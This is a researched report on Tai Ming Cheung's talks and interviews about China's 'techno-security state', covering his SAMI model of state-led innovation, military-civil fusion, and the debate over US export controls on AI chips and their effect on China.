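# Tai Ming Cheung's interviews and talks on "Innovate to Dominate"

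## What is the techno-security state, and where did Cheung present the idea?

Tai Ming Cheung is a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies how China builds military and technological power. Cornell University Press published his book *Innovate to Dominate: The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* in August 2022. In it he asks whether and when China will overtake the United States as the world's leading technological and security power. He has since explained the argument on podcasts, at a book launch in Washington and in lectures from Texas to Singapore.

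Before his university career, Cheung worked in Hong Kong, China and Japan from the mid-1980s to 2002, first as a journalist for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* and then as a political and business risk consultant, according to IGCC's *Tai Ming Cheung*, the profile on his institute's website. He took a doctorate in war studies at King's College London. His first book was about the Chinese military's move into business, and *Fortifying China* (2009) was about the defence industry. In UC San Diego's *Innovate to Dominate*, a written interview from around the time of the new book's release, he called that industry "only one element of a broader set of issues", which he tried to cover in the 2022 book. Between the start of his research, around 2010, and its completion, many governments went from seeing China as a partner in technology and development to seeing it as a competitor or a threat.

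Since 2012 he has led the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a network of researchers from across the University of California and from two national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. He now appears to share the post. IGCC's *Developments in Chinese Defense and Strategic Innovation and Industrial Base* (2026), an advertisement for a training course in Washington that May, still listed him as "director". By 28 April 2026, IDSA's *Prof Tai Ming Cheung Delivers Talk on ‘Bigger, Stronger, Smarter’* (2026), a notice from an Indian defence institute, listed him as "co-director". IGCC's undated profile of him also uses that title.

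The institute's funding is relevant to weighing what Cheung says, because he is describing a rival of the government that sponsors much of its research. This doesn't make his account of China wrong. Horwitz (2022), in *Five-Year Review of the Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation*, forwarded the findings of a university committee, which reported that US military agencies sponsored the largest number of IGCC's funded projects. Cheung had written most of the 20 external grants on the committee's list.

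### The argument and its terms

Cheung's thesis rests on the claim that national security, innovation and economic development converge in a "techno-security domain", which has become the centre of power and prosperity in the twenty-first century, according to IGCC's *Innovate to Dominate*, the institute's page for the book. Cheung also included military power when he spoke in a series for US Indo-Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for the region, in March 2023. NSI's *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* (2023), a written summary of the session, describes the domain as "where national security, technological innovation, military power, and economic development converge".

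A techno-security *state* organises itself around this domain. The fullest definition comes from a guest lecture at Baylor University in Texas in spring 2025. *Dr. Cheung discusses China’s techno-security state in the Department’s guest lecture* (Snyder, 2025) describes "an innovation-centered, security-maximizing regime" that meets its security needs through economic, technological and military power. Such a government puts security first, relies on new technology as the main way of getting it, and runs economic, scientific and defence policy as parts of one effort. The description would not fit a country with a large army and a stagnant economy, or a rich trading country that left its defence to others.

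The definition also applies to countries other than China. In *Book Talk*, an interview on the podcast Talking Policy, Cheung (2022) said that Russia has a techno-security state too, and that the war in Ukraine had made its military-industrial complex more important. NSI reported that he told the Indo-Pacific Command audience that the United States had competed in this domain against both Russia and Japan in the 1980s. In his account, China differs in how far the state directs the work. He calls its way of running priority programmes the SAMI model.

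At Baylor, Cheung attributed China's turn towards a techno-security state to changed perceptions of threat, a changed international setting and Xi Jinping's centralisation of power. Earlier leaders had prioritised economic development and put limited resources into defence. According to NSI's summary of the 2023 session, observers expected Xi to do the same when he took over in 2012. He tied growth to national security instead. Cheung emphasised Xi's conclusion from the Soviet collapse that China could avoid the same fate only if the Communist Party's hold on power was secure. "Security" in Cheung's term therefore covers the survival of the ruling party as well as the defence of the country.

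Snyder listed four pillars that Cheung identified under the Chinese version:

- national security
- innovation-driven development
- intensified military modernisation
- the tight integration of military and civilian systems

Under the military pillar, Xi wants the People's Liberation Army fully modernised by 2035 and able to challenge the United States for global military leadership by 2049. Cheung told the Baylor audience that China's planners had expected to reach those goals in peacetime, but that rising tensions had sped up the work. In *Back to the Future*, a paper from the following month, Cheung (2025) used "militarization" to mean the mobilisation of major parts of the nation and economy for armed conflict and militarised competition.

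Cheung has been careful about predicting whether China will win. On its page for the book, IGCC calls the state-led model "a winning formula so far" but adds that the hardest test lies ahead, as China begins to compete directly with the United States. When the host of Talking Policy asked whether China would become the global techno-security superpower, Cheung replied that if he knew the answer he "wouldn't be just a regular professor". He also said in that interview that the United States was still far more innovative, and in March 2023 he concluded that it kept an overall strategic advantage.

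Cheung has also tried to distinguish the techno-security state from the wider Chinese economy. He said on Talking Policy that the book concerns "strategic capabilities in the national security realm as opposed to the commercial marketplace". He estimated that the techno-security state makes up less than 10 percent of China's gross domestic product, counting state funding, financial investment, the defence industry, and industries such as aviation, shipbuilding and space that serve both civilian and military customers. He said the rest is ordinary commerce that threatens nobody, and he warned against making China into a "techno-security monster". He did not explain the calculation in the interview, and a wider list of sectors with military uses would raise the figure.

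Technology of this kind is usually called "dual-use" because it has both civilian and military applications. Examples include satellite launchers and shipyards that can build both tankers and destroyers. At Baylor, Cheung credited much of American strength in the first Cold War to a dual-use system of innovation, in which the same universities and companies served the economy and the armed forces. He argued that China is now imitating that system.

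China's policy for doing so is military-civil fusion, a national strategy to join civilian and military technology, industry and research so that the armed forces can draw on innovation from anywhere in the country. Dual-use, by contrast, describes a technology. A drone motor is dual-use in any country, whether or not the government plans to bring its maker into defence work. Snyder reported from the lecture that Chinese authorities no longer promote the strategy in public because of Western scrutiny, but Cheung said that they still pursue it intensely. IGCC's outline for its 2026 course paired military-civil fusion with a newer term, "National Strategic Integration".

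Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. In the dispute with China, the term mostly means American limits on advanced chips and the tools for making them. Such limits are hardest to draw for dual-use technology. A chip for a commercial data centre can also do military work, and if the buyer's government is trying to merge its civilian and military industries, the seller has little assurance about where the chip will end up. The limits also change with policy. In CNAS's *Washington's New China Tech Strategy*, a podcast interview from January 2026, the speakers discussed why Washington had rolled back certain technology export restrictions.

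### The appearances and their records

The most complete record of Cheung explaining all this is the July 2022 episode of Talking Policy, which is produced by his own institute, IGCC. The audio, IGCC's *Book Talk* (2022), runs 28 minutes and has a full, lightly edited transcript, with square brackets where an editor has completed a phrase. The host, Lindsay Morgan, asked broad questions about China's model, Xi's power and the war in Ukraine and rarely challenged his answers, so the episode records his argument well but does little to test it. UC San Diego's written interview also gives his own words, though he spends more of it on how the book came about than on China.

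Other people wrote summaries of two other talks. NSI's summary of the Indo-Pacific Command session is a few paragraphs long, and Clara Snyder wrote her report of the Baylor lecture as a final-year student. Most of the wording is theirs, so a phrase in either text may not be Cheung's. The two accounts were written two years apart for very different readers, but they agree on the main points: the dates of 2035 and 2049, Xi's departure from his predecessors' priorities, and the need to bring civilian firms into military work. Baylor also keeps a recording of the lecture, labelled 1 April 2025.

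Recordings exist for two more appearances. *China's drive for innovation, with Tai Ming Cheung* is a 26-minute podcast that MERICS, the Berlin institute for China studies, recorded during a conference in September 2023. Cheung appears with Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who heads the institute's work on science and technology. MERICS lists the topics as China's national innovation system, the threat of militarised science and technology, science diplomacy, and the need for more clarity about what falls under national security. The last topic is close to the difficulty with the 10 percent estimate, but the list does not show which speaker took which view. The other recording is a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with Jude Blanchette, who held its chair in China studies. The broadcaster NTD reposted the announcement and CSIS's video.

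For most of the remaining events, the only public record is an announcement, which shows little beyond what the organisers planned. IGCC's *Book Launch* (2022) announced an event at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, with Phillip Saunders of the National Defense University and Joshua Marcuse of Google Cloud as moderators. University of Notre Dame's *China’s Rise as a Techno-Security State* (2022) gives Cheung's biography and a date. IGCC's *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* (2023) describes his talk at his own university in one sentence.

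Two announcements from November 2024 give more detail. Yale-NUS College in Singapore advertised a lecture by Cheung on a "global techno-security Cold War" with the Asia-Pacific on its front line, in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* (2024). Three days later, he was due to explain the concept of the techno-security state, its principles and China's progress at the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, according to the foundation's *Chinese Techno-Security State* (2024).

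The abstract for SOAS's undated webinar, *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State Under Xi Jinping*, calls China "a security-maximizing state", the same expression Snyder wrote down in 2025. The speaker's biography on the page lists books from 2009, 2014 and 2018 but not *Innovate to Dominate*, so the webinar probably took place before August 2022. If so, Cheung was using these terms before the book appeared and kept using them for years afterwards.

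By 2025, the advertised topics of Cheung's interviews and talks had begun to change. The Wire China's *Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping’s Militarization of China* (2025) is behind a paywall, but its title shows the newer focus on militarisation. In April 2026, he spoke at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi on the "coming of age" of China's defence innovation and industrial systems. IGCC advertised a course led by Cheung for the following month, and its programme also included the militarisation of the Chinese state and economy, but the course was training for accepted applicants, not a public talk. A search found no interview with him on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast.

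| Date | Host | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before August 2022 | SOAS China Institute, online | Webinar, chaired by Steve Tsang | Abstract from SOAS |
| 26 July 2022 | Talking Policy, IGCC's podcast | Interview with Lindsay Morgan | Full transcript of Cheung; audio from IGCC |
| 2022, before the Party Congress that autumn | UC San Diego | Written interview | Full text from UC San Diego |
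| 19 October 2022 | CSBA, Washington | Book launch | Announcement from IGCC |
| 29 November 2022 | CSIS, Washington | Discussion with Jude Blanchette | Announcement and CSIS video, via NTD |
| 6 December 2022 | Notre Dame International Security Center | Seminar | Event page from University of Notre Dame |
| 9 March 2023 | UC San Diego | Talk, moderated by Barry Naughton | Short notice from IGCC |
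| 29 March 2023 (19 March in one field of the page) | US Indo-Pacific Command series | Speaker session | Summary from NSI |
| 5–6 September 2023 | MERICS, Berlin | Podcast | Audio and list of topics from MERICS |
| 8 November 2024 | Yale-NUS College, Singapore | Lecture, moderated by Chin-Hao Huang | Abstract from Yale-NUS College |
| 11 November 2024 | Observer Research Foundation, New Delhi | Discussion | Announcement from ORF |
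| 1 April 2025 | Baylor University, Texas | Guest lecture | Report by Snyder; recording |
| 3 August 2025 | The Wire China | Interview | Paywalled article in The Wire China |
| 28 April 2026 | MP-IDSA, New Delhi | Talk, moderated by M. S. Prathibha | Title and short notice from IDSA |

Several of these hosts were also colleagues of Cheung's. Barry Naughton, the moderator in March 2023, was working with him on a State Department-funded study of Chinese innovation and industrial policy. According to CSBA's *Tai Ming Cheung*, Cheung is a non-resident senior fellow at the think tank, which held the launch, and co-wrote a 2023 study of US–China competition in defence innovation with its president.

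## How did Cheung explain the way China's system works?

The host of Talking Policy asked Cheung where China stood and how it had got there. Cheung said the answer usually took ten hours, then summarized it in a few minutes.

In 1949, when the Communist Party took power, China was like a nineteenth-century farming country, only very large. Under Mao Zedong it tried to catch up and mostly failed. Cheung blamed an ideological party that made "a lot of foolish mistakes", and bad relations with both the Soviet Union and the United States, which often left China on the outside. Deng Xiaoping's leadership turned to reform and economic growth at the end of the 1970s. By the beginning of this century, Cheung said, China had the world's second-largest economy but was still "a second or third rank technological power". (He was a few years early on the economy: China passed Japan in 2010.)

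### Absorption and its limits

China narrowed the technological gap mainly by absorption. Cheung (2018), in *How China’s Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country’s Military Technological Rise*, defined absorption as acquiring foreign technology and know-how, then digesting, adapting and re-engineering it for local needs. This approach is cheap and quick because someone else has already found a working design. Aviation, naval shipbuilding and some types of precision missile benefited most.

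On Talking Policy, Cheung said the Chinese see a limit to absorption. They know how to copy and re-engineer, but "that will never get us to the front." He didn't explain why in the interview, though his 2018 brief suggests a reason. A defence industry that relies on absorbing foreign technology spends more on engineering, especially reverse engineering, and less on research. Once it catches up with the leaders, it has nothing left to copy and too few researchers to work out what should come next. Absorption also requires access to foreign technology, and by 2025, in Cheung's account, Chinese planners assumed that access to Western science and technology was ending for good.

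China therefore wants to become an original innovator, which takes a long time. In 21st Century China Center's *A New Era of Chinese Technology and Innovation*, an interview from late 2020, Cheung said that a new generation of technology takes 10 to 15 years and needs skilled people, finance and companies. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) estimated that China would need at least another one to two decades to build a world-class system of original innovation. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but the later one doesn't suggest that the wait has become shorter.

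The figures in the 2025 report show that China's results lag behind its spending. China spent 2.6 percent of its gross domestic product on research and development in 2023, compared with 3.45 percent in the United States. It invested in 33 "big science" projects between 1960 and 2010, and Cheung expected the total to reach the mid-70s by the end of 2025, more than any other country has. Only a handful are world-class. Absorption continues alongside the new effort.

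### The SAMI model, letter by letter

On Talking Policy, Cheung used the SAMI model to explain how China gets big projects done. S stands for selective, because the state picks a small number of priority programmes. A is for authoritarian, which describes both the political system and how projects are managed, since the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, or even Xi may oversee one. M is for mobilisation. Once leaders settle on a priority, they can bring in the best people and institutions from across the country in a way Cheung thinks the American system cannot.

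The I stands for innovation, and Cheung asked whether the work was original or absorptive. Selection, authority and mobilisation are ways of organising work, and a government can use them to copy or to invent. He made this explicit in an online talk for a Japanese audience on 20 September 2022. According to the University of Tokyo's *SSU Forum "The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State Under Xi Jinping"*, he used "SAMI-A" for improving on existing technology and "SAMI-B" for original work that leads to new products. He said Xi had decided to move China from SAMI-A to SAMI-B.

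Cheung's main example is "two bombs, one satellite", the Chinese name for the programmes that produced nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites. He mentioned these programmes in one sentence on Talking Policy, and in the 2025 report he described what each element contributed.

Selection came first because China was poor and war-ravaged and had only a rudimentary scientific base. Leaders gave major funding to very few projects, mostly for nuclear deterrence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed a satellite in 1958, but in January 1959 the official in charge postponed it to focus on more basic technology such as sounding rockets. A new satellite programme began only in August 1965.

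The authoritarian element was direct control by the party leadership, which set up a Central Special Commission in 1962 to oversee all the projects. Cheung (2024), in *China Is Making a Play for Global Techno-Security Leadership*, added that Premier Zhou Enlai headed the commission, which stood outside the state planning system. Mobilisation partly made up for China's poverty, as the state drew materials, staff and institutes from wherever it could find them. The bureaucracy was badly fragmented, but the fear of attack made mobilisation easy to justify.

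China depended on Soviet technology in the 1950s, Cheung said in the 2020 interview, but Moscow cut China off when it wanted the most important parts. The weapons scientists therefore had to do original work while most of Chinese industry was still copying foreign designs. They tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, two years after the commission was founded. China combined a nuclear weapon with a missile in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

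This example doesn't fit well with the history Cheung told at the start of the interview, in which absorption comes first and original innovation is the new ambition. By his own account, some Chinese scientists were already doing original work in the 1960s. But he wrote that this originality stayed largely within research and development, and that China produced few strategic weapons in Mao's time. A few working bombs can deter an enemy, but advanced chips, where American restrictions now test the model, have to be mass-produced at a price customers will pay.

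He was also imprecise about dates on the podcast, where he listed hypersonic weapons among the quick successes that began in the 1950s. In the 2025 report he traced them to the 995 programme, which China started after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

In *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement*, the book's chapter on SAMI, Cheung (2022) argued that steady attention from top leaders and national mobilisation were the main reasons China succeeded in large, complex projects, ahead of inventive thinking. That is plausible for the nuclear bomb, but a fair test would include projects that had the same attention and failed, and he named none on Talking Policy.

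By November 2025 Cheung had changed the S in SAMI from "selective" to "strong", because China is now rich enough to pursue many goals at once. He calls the Xi-era version SAMI 2.0. The revision makes the model less useful as an explanation, because it replaces part of how the system worked with a result its leaders hope for. Those leaders are also still selective. The report describes a new party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose tasks include deciding on major national research projects.

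### The weaknesses he conceded

Cheung described the model's weaknesses in the same answer as its strengths. He said the state picks winners and losers, and "often the state doesn't do a very good job". Orders come from the top and there is little competition, which is bad for innovation. There is also little transparency, and the model struggles when the economy is weak or funding is short. Dependence on money is probably the most serious of these problems, because Cheung said that heavy funding, momentum and the SAMI system itself kept the others in check. China's economy was slowing when he spoke, partly because of COVID.

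Cheung was just as critical when he spoke to specialists. NSI reported from his 2023 session for Indo-Pacific Command that top-down government limits China's ability to foster innovation in its otherwise robust private sector. In the Tokyo discussion, he called China's record in strategic defence innovation mixed and said the bureaucracy had obstinately resisted Xi's attempts to move resources.

Chinese planners have tried to deal with limited competition. Cheung wrote in 2025 that research teams from different industries compete to join projects under what planners call the "new whole-of-nation system". The Chang'e 4 lunar mission, for example, took bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry. But large state-owned enterprises lead the two dozen consortia that the central government has set up, with universities and private companies as members. Competition of this kind does little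 to correct a bad choice of project, because firms compete only to join projects that the state has already chosen.

Two assessments from November 2025 suggest that these weaknesses have held China back less than a listener in 2022 might have expected. One of them, the chapter *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credited comprehensive planning, massive state funding and adaptive implementation with overcoming earlier failures of industrial policy. This supports Cheung's view that money makes up for many faults, but it doesn't show what would happen if the money ran short.

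Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) noted that China had entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index that year. The index covers whole economies, so a high rank is weak evidence that SAMI works for weapons or other strategic technology. Cheung stresses an authoritarian government's power to command, while the article described rulers who have learned to control people more subtly, by delaying access to information and drowning out dissent where they might once have banned it.

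### Statist and anti-statist models

On Talking Policy, Cheung said that in the statist model the state leads and decisions run from the top down. He called the American model anti-statist. The US government provides a lot of funding and says what the military wants, but leaves private companies to work out how to deliver it. Cheung's distinction is about who decides how to do the work. The anti-statist label is a little misleading, because the US government pays for so much research and buys the results.

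In the 2020 interview Cheung said the American system has drawbacks too, because a decentralised country cannot concentrate its efforts as China does. He said this hurts most at the start of a mobilisation. Since 2024 he has urged Washington to create a cabinet-level department for science, technology and innovation, which would move the United States a step towards central direction. In 2025 he warned that the Trump administration's cuts to federal research could let China catch up sooner.

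The two models last competed in the first Cold War, which the United States won "very, very clearly". Cheung said China has mitigated some of the Soviet Union's fundamental weaknesses and has more strengths, but he didn't list them on the podcast. His 2018 brief gives more detail. In the 1950s China imported a Soviet-style command economy that separated defence from civilian industry, and its state defence corporations obstructed innovation until the end of the 1990s. Beijing then downsized them, relieved them of debt and let them raise money on the capital markets. Under Xi it gave market forces a larger role while keeping the state in charge, and began pushing the civilian and defence sectors to integrate.

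These reforms changed how the defence corporations work, so they are a better reason than funding alone to expect China's outcome to differ from the Soviet Union's. But they were incomplete, and the 2018 brief still described tight controls on competition within the defence industry and weakness in high-end manufacturing.

### Four pillars at Baylor, five strategies on paper

Cheung's written work shows how the four pillars of his 2025 Baylor lecture fit together. The national security pillar includes surveillance and control of information, because Xi regards internal and political threats as the most dangerous. Innovation-driven development is a 2016 strategy that, Cheung said in a 2020 interview, replaced Deng's reliance on exports and foreign companies. Military modernisation makes the armed forces a demanding customer for the new technology. Military-civil fusion, which Xi made a national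 priority in 2015, connects the armed forces to the civilian economy.

Fusion is related to Cheung's point that China is copying America's Cold War dual-use system. Snyder reported his view that the present rivalry depends on which country better integrates new technology into both commerce and the armed forces. China is trying to reproduce the American result by different means. The American system was largely bottom-up, whereas a party commission under Xi directs China's effort. The summary of the Tokyo talk describes the Chinese design as lacking bottom-up and market influences. Cheung suggested at Baylor that the performance of the two systems of government may decide the contest.

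Cheung (2022), in *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, a policy brief published six weeks after the podcast, listed five strategies. The one missing from the Baylor pillars is economic securitisation, or protecting the economy against sanctions, supply failures and other shocks from abroad. Chinese leaders added it in the late 2010s, after American sanctions in 2018 on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, showed them how exposed they were. In 2020 Xi proposed "dual circulation", a policy of relying more on domestic demand and on supply chains that China controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Chinese analysts urged Beijing to prepare for measures like the freezing of Russia's foreign currency assets.

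Cheung probably didn't drop the fifth strategy, economic securitisation, just to make the lecture simpler, because he presented all five aloud in Tokyo and used only four in a short book chapter written around the same time as the brief. The omission matters because audiences then hear more about China's ambitions than about its fear of being cut off.

The podcast interview centres on SAMI, while the brief mentions "selective authoritarian mobilization" only in passing. Cheung also said more about the system's weaknesses on the podcast. In the brief he warned about pandemic lockdowns and the crackdown on technology companies but left out the state's poor record of picking winners.

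Cheung gives a fuller account of Chinese politics in the brief. His definition there includes "the powerful influence of domestic pro-security coalitions", so groups with an interest in more security spending help Xi drive the system. He also complicates the podcast's top-down picture by noting that China's innovation strategy calls for a more decentralised system, in which companies and experts have a larger part but the state keeps its central role.

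Cheung was also more open about the limits of the evidence in writing than on the podcast, where he did not warn listeners about them. China's military strategic guidelines are classified, and the government has not published its military-civil fusion strategy, so outsiders have to reconstruct both from speeches, white papers and official articles.

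## What did Cheung say about AI and semiconductors?

Cheung usually brought up AI and semiconductors as examples in a larger argument about whether China can move from copying to inventing. He gave his longest answer about them before the book came out and before the United States imposed broad controls on chips. His most detailed statements since then are in his testimony to a commission that advises Congress.

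### Before the book

*Tai Ming Cheung on the New Era of Chinese Technology and Innovation* is an interview with the 21st Century China Center that IGCC published in January 2021 (Cheung, 2021). In it, Cheung applied his estimate of 10 to 15 years for a new generation of technology to AI and quantum technology in particular. He said Xi's government was building the "whole ecosystem" that such fields require.

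His discussion of 5G mobile networks helps show what he meant by an ecosystem. Chinese companies had started early and sold good hardware cheaply, but he thought the United States and other countries were ahead in the more fundamental innovations. He thought the West would have the advantage if the competition over 5G turned out to be a long one.

The interviewer asked whether American limits on sensitive exports would impede Chinese innovation or spur it. Cheung compared semiconductors with the strategic technology that the Soviet Union withheld from China, a refusal that pushed China into its "two bombs, one satellite" programmes. He said Xi and military leaders regularly invoke the spirit of those programmes, and Xi claims that attempts to shut China out only spur it on. Cheung was more cautious. He called the situation "a good opportunity" for China to stop absorbing foreign technology,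 but said the problem was time.

In July 2022, a few weeks before the book appeared, the host of Talking Policy asked Cheung where China was doing really well. He listed supercomputers, AI, quantum technologies and space, and called them "pockets of excellence". He added that China's strength in AI lay in "the ability to use information" and not necessarily in the technology. He didn't explain the remark, but he may have meant the state's use of the data it collects, or a more general skill in applying AI.

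Cheung placed China as a whole "half a generation to a generation" behind the leading countries. If a generation lasts 10 to 15 years, as he said in his earlier interview, the gap would be five to 15 years. In AI chips, where Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, it would be only six months to a year.

### The October 2022 controls and the 2023 testimony

Washington had already restricted individual Chinese companies, barring Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, from buying advanced components in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended restrictions to China as a whole, limiting sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Harrell (2024) testified to a congressional commission that controls on single firms had become hard to enforce because China is opaque and goods could change hands inside the country. The new rules were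 meant to slow China's progress in chips and AI, and they covered products that China could not readily get at home. Washington widened them in October 2023.

Cheung launched his book in Washington twelve days after the first of these rules. But NSI's summary of his session the following March does not mention AI or chips, and MERICS's description of its September 2023 podcast refers only to "decoupling and de-risking" in general.

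On 13 April 2023, six months after the new rules, Cheung told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2023) that China was turning to home-grown innovation. He attributed this partly to China's fear of being "strangled" by export controls and sanctions, and partly to the country having grown richer and more capable. He expected the shift to be a key driver over the next 10 to 15 years.

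In his written testimony, Cheung said China's five-year plan for 2021–25 called for faster progress in "intelligentization", the Chinese term for preparing for wars in which AI, quantum information, big data and cloud computing play a central role. He took this to mean more emphasis on autonomous and unmanned weapons. The plan also called for the armed forces and civilian bodies to develop AI and quantum technology together.

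In all these answers, Cheung discussed AI in terms of national power, meaning whether China can invent, build and use it well enough to compete with the United States. He did not discuss AI safety, in the sense of whether advanced systems will behave as their makers intend. He described autonomous weapons as a goal of Chinese planners but did not assess the risk of accidents. Bresnick (2026) did raise a risk of that kind in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, warning that the Chinese military could cause miscalculation and unintended escalation if it combines AI tools for advising commanders with systems for making deepfakes.

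### Does cutting China off slow it down or spur it on?

Cheung argued, roughly, that China has lost access to foreign technology before and built its own, and that losing access again gives its leaders a reason to fund original research. But that research, he said, is slow to produce results. He did not say which effect would be larger, and the evidence for each part of the argument is mixed.

The Soviet precedent is a weak guide to chips. A working bomb design can stay much the same for years, whereas the leading chipmakers constantly improve their products. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced. Huawei then lost access to TSMC under restrictions that predated the 2022 rules. McGuire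 said it made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei's engineers could design a chip, but China had no substitute for the machines that print the finest circuits.

Cheung's own testimony contains a closer precedent, in which he wrote that China's defence researchers had probably turned to original work much earlier than civilian ones because they had faced Western sanctions since the end of the 1980s. Yet three decades into those sanctions, Carolyn Bartholomew, the chairman of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said at the same hearing that China still struggled to make high-performance fighter engines and submarine propulsion.

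In *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that tighter export controls were unlikely to affect Chinese innovation in missiles and space, where China already led the world. Controls do the most harm where a country still depends on foreign suppliers, as China does for advanced chips.

There is good evidence that the controls increased China's effort. CSIS reported that in March 2023 Beijing put Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and two toolmakers at the centre of a new drive for self-reliance. SMIC later made a phone chip for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process, an advanced manufacturing standard that many in Washington had hoped to stop it from reaching. Lim (2025) found that China had put even more money into its technology industry since the controls began.

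Two company leaders have gone further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025), and Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, thanked Washington for the pressure in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. But Huang wants to sell chips in China, and Xu was explaining his own company's success.

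China's drive for self-reliance also began before the export controls. Beijing issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Thorbecke (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, concluded that outside pressure had made China "double down" on an aim it already had.

A better test came when Washington eased its controls. It let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, from July 2025 and approved the more capable H200 that December. If US pressure were the main reason for China's drive for self-sufficiency, its leaders should have relaxed that drive too. Instead, Bresnick reported in June 2026, they had not yet approved imports of the H200 and had told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. He argued that because Beijing expects to lose access at any time, strict controls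 would now add little to the drive for self-sufficiency but would still slow its AI development. His argument is convincing for 2026 but applies less well to 2022, when the controls may have helped to create that expectation. Elsa Kania, who testified beside Cheung in 2023, worried that the restrictions, while causing "near-term pain", were also pushing Beijing to spend more on overcoming its dependence.

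It is too early to test the estimate of 10 to 15 years. The period ends between 2024 and 2029 if counted from the 2014 policy, or between 2032 and 2037 if counted from the October 2022 controls. In 2021 Cheung suggested watching China's research spending and its training of scientists. The start was modest by that measure. He said in his testimony that the plan for 2021–25 would raise basic research from about 6 percent of research spending to 8 percent, compared with 17 percent in the United States in 2017.

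So far, the controls seem to have increased China's efforts more than its results. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip was a real advance, but two years later McGuire thought Huawei was probably still stuck at that standard.

### Chips and models in 2026

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

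China also makes far fewer chips. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the United States' total of about 6.9 million. Bresnick put Huawei's output of computing capacity at less than 1 percent of its American competitors'.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei would need to make about 200 million of its best chips to match Nvidia in 2027. He calculated that even on generous assumptions, this would use 11 million silicon wafers, compared with TSMC's entire production of 17 million a year.

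Feith, Bresnick and McGuire all favour strict controls, so they have a reason to stress China's weakness. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, conceded part of their case. According to TechCentral's *Huawei bets on brains over brawn in AI chip race* (2025), he said that Huawei's chips were one generation behind American ones and that the company could make up some of the difference by linking many together. McGuire accepted that linking works but argued that Huawei cannot make enough chips to link.

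Ren's "one generation" matches the upper end of Cheung's 2022 estimate almost word for word, which shows how uninformative "generation" is as a unit. McGuire interprets Huawei's own plans to mean that the company will not equal the H100 until late 2027, five years after Nvidia released it.

The gap in AI models is much smaller. In an early 2025 report that Lim quoted, CSIS analysts called it "unrealistic" to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive controls. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind. Cheung's doubt about China's AI technology has therefore held up for chips but not for models. He saw the reverse in 5G, where China was strong in hardware and weaker in the rest.

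Part of the quality of Chinese models also comes from American hardware. Bresnick noted that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model that made it famous, and ByteDance and Alibaba use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Chinese startup Zhipu AI recently released a model trained on domestic chips, a sign that this may be changing. But China may still lack the chips to train many such models, or to run them for hundreds of millions of users.

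### Using information and spreading technology

Cheung's remark that China is good at using information seems to conflict with the work of Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University. Commissioner Goodwin of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission summarised for Cheung's panel the argument Ding had made at an earlier hearing in spring 2023. Ding argued that after inventing a technology, a country also has to spread it, adopt it and put it to practical use. He considers this "diffusion capacity" arguably a better predictor of long-term growth than measures of invention. He finds that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and worse at spreading it than the United States is.

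Goodwin asked how this affected China's armed forces, and Cheung largely agreed with Ding. He said Chinese defence specialists report that only 10 to 15 percent of their research reaches production, compared with 60 to 70 percent in advanced industrial countries. He called the figures "questionable" but described diffusion as one of the system's "big Achilles heels".

These numbers measure how much research becomes a product, while diffusion in Ding's sense also covers how many people and firms then use it. According to Goodwin's summary, Ding also granted that measures of invention may suit military questions better. Kania added that results vary by sector, and cited drones as a technology that the Chinese military has embraced.

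Cheung's two statements can both be true, because a security ministry may use AI very well on the data it holds while weapons laboratories struggle to get inventions into production and ordinary firms adopt new tools slowly. But he made the podcast remark about AI in general, and he did not return to it at the hearing.

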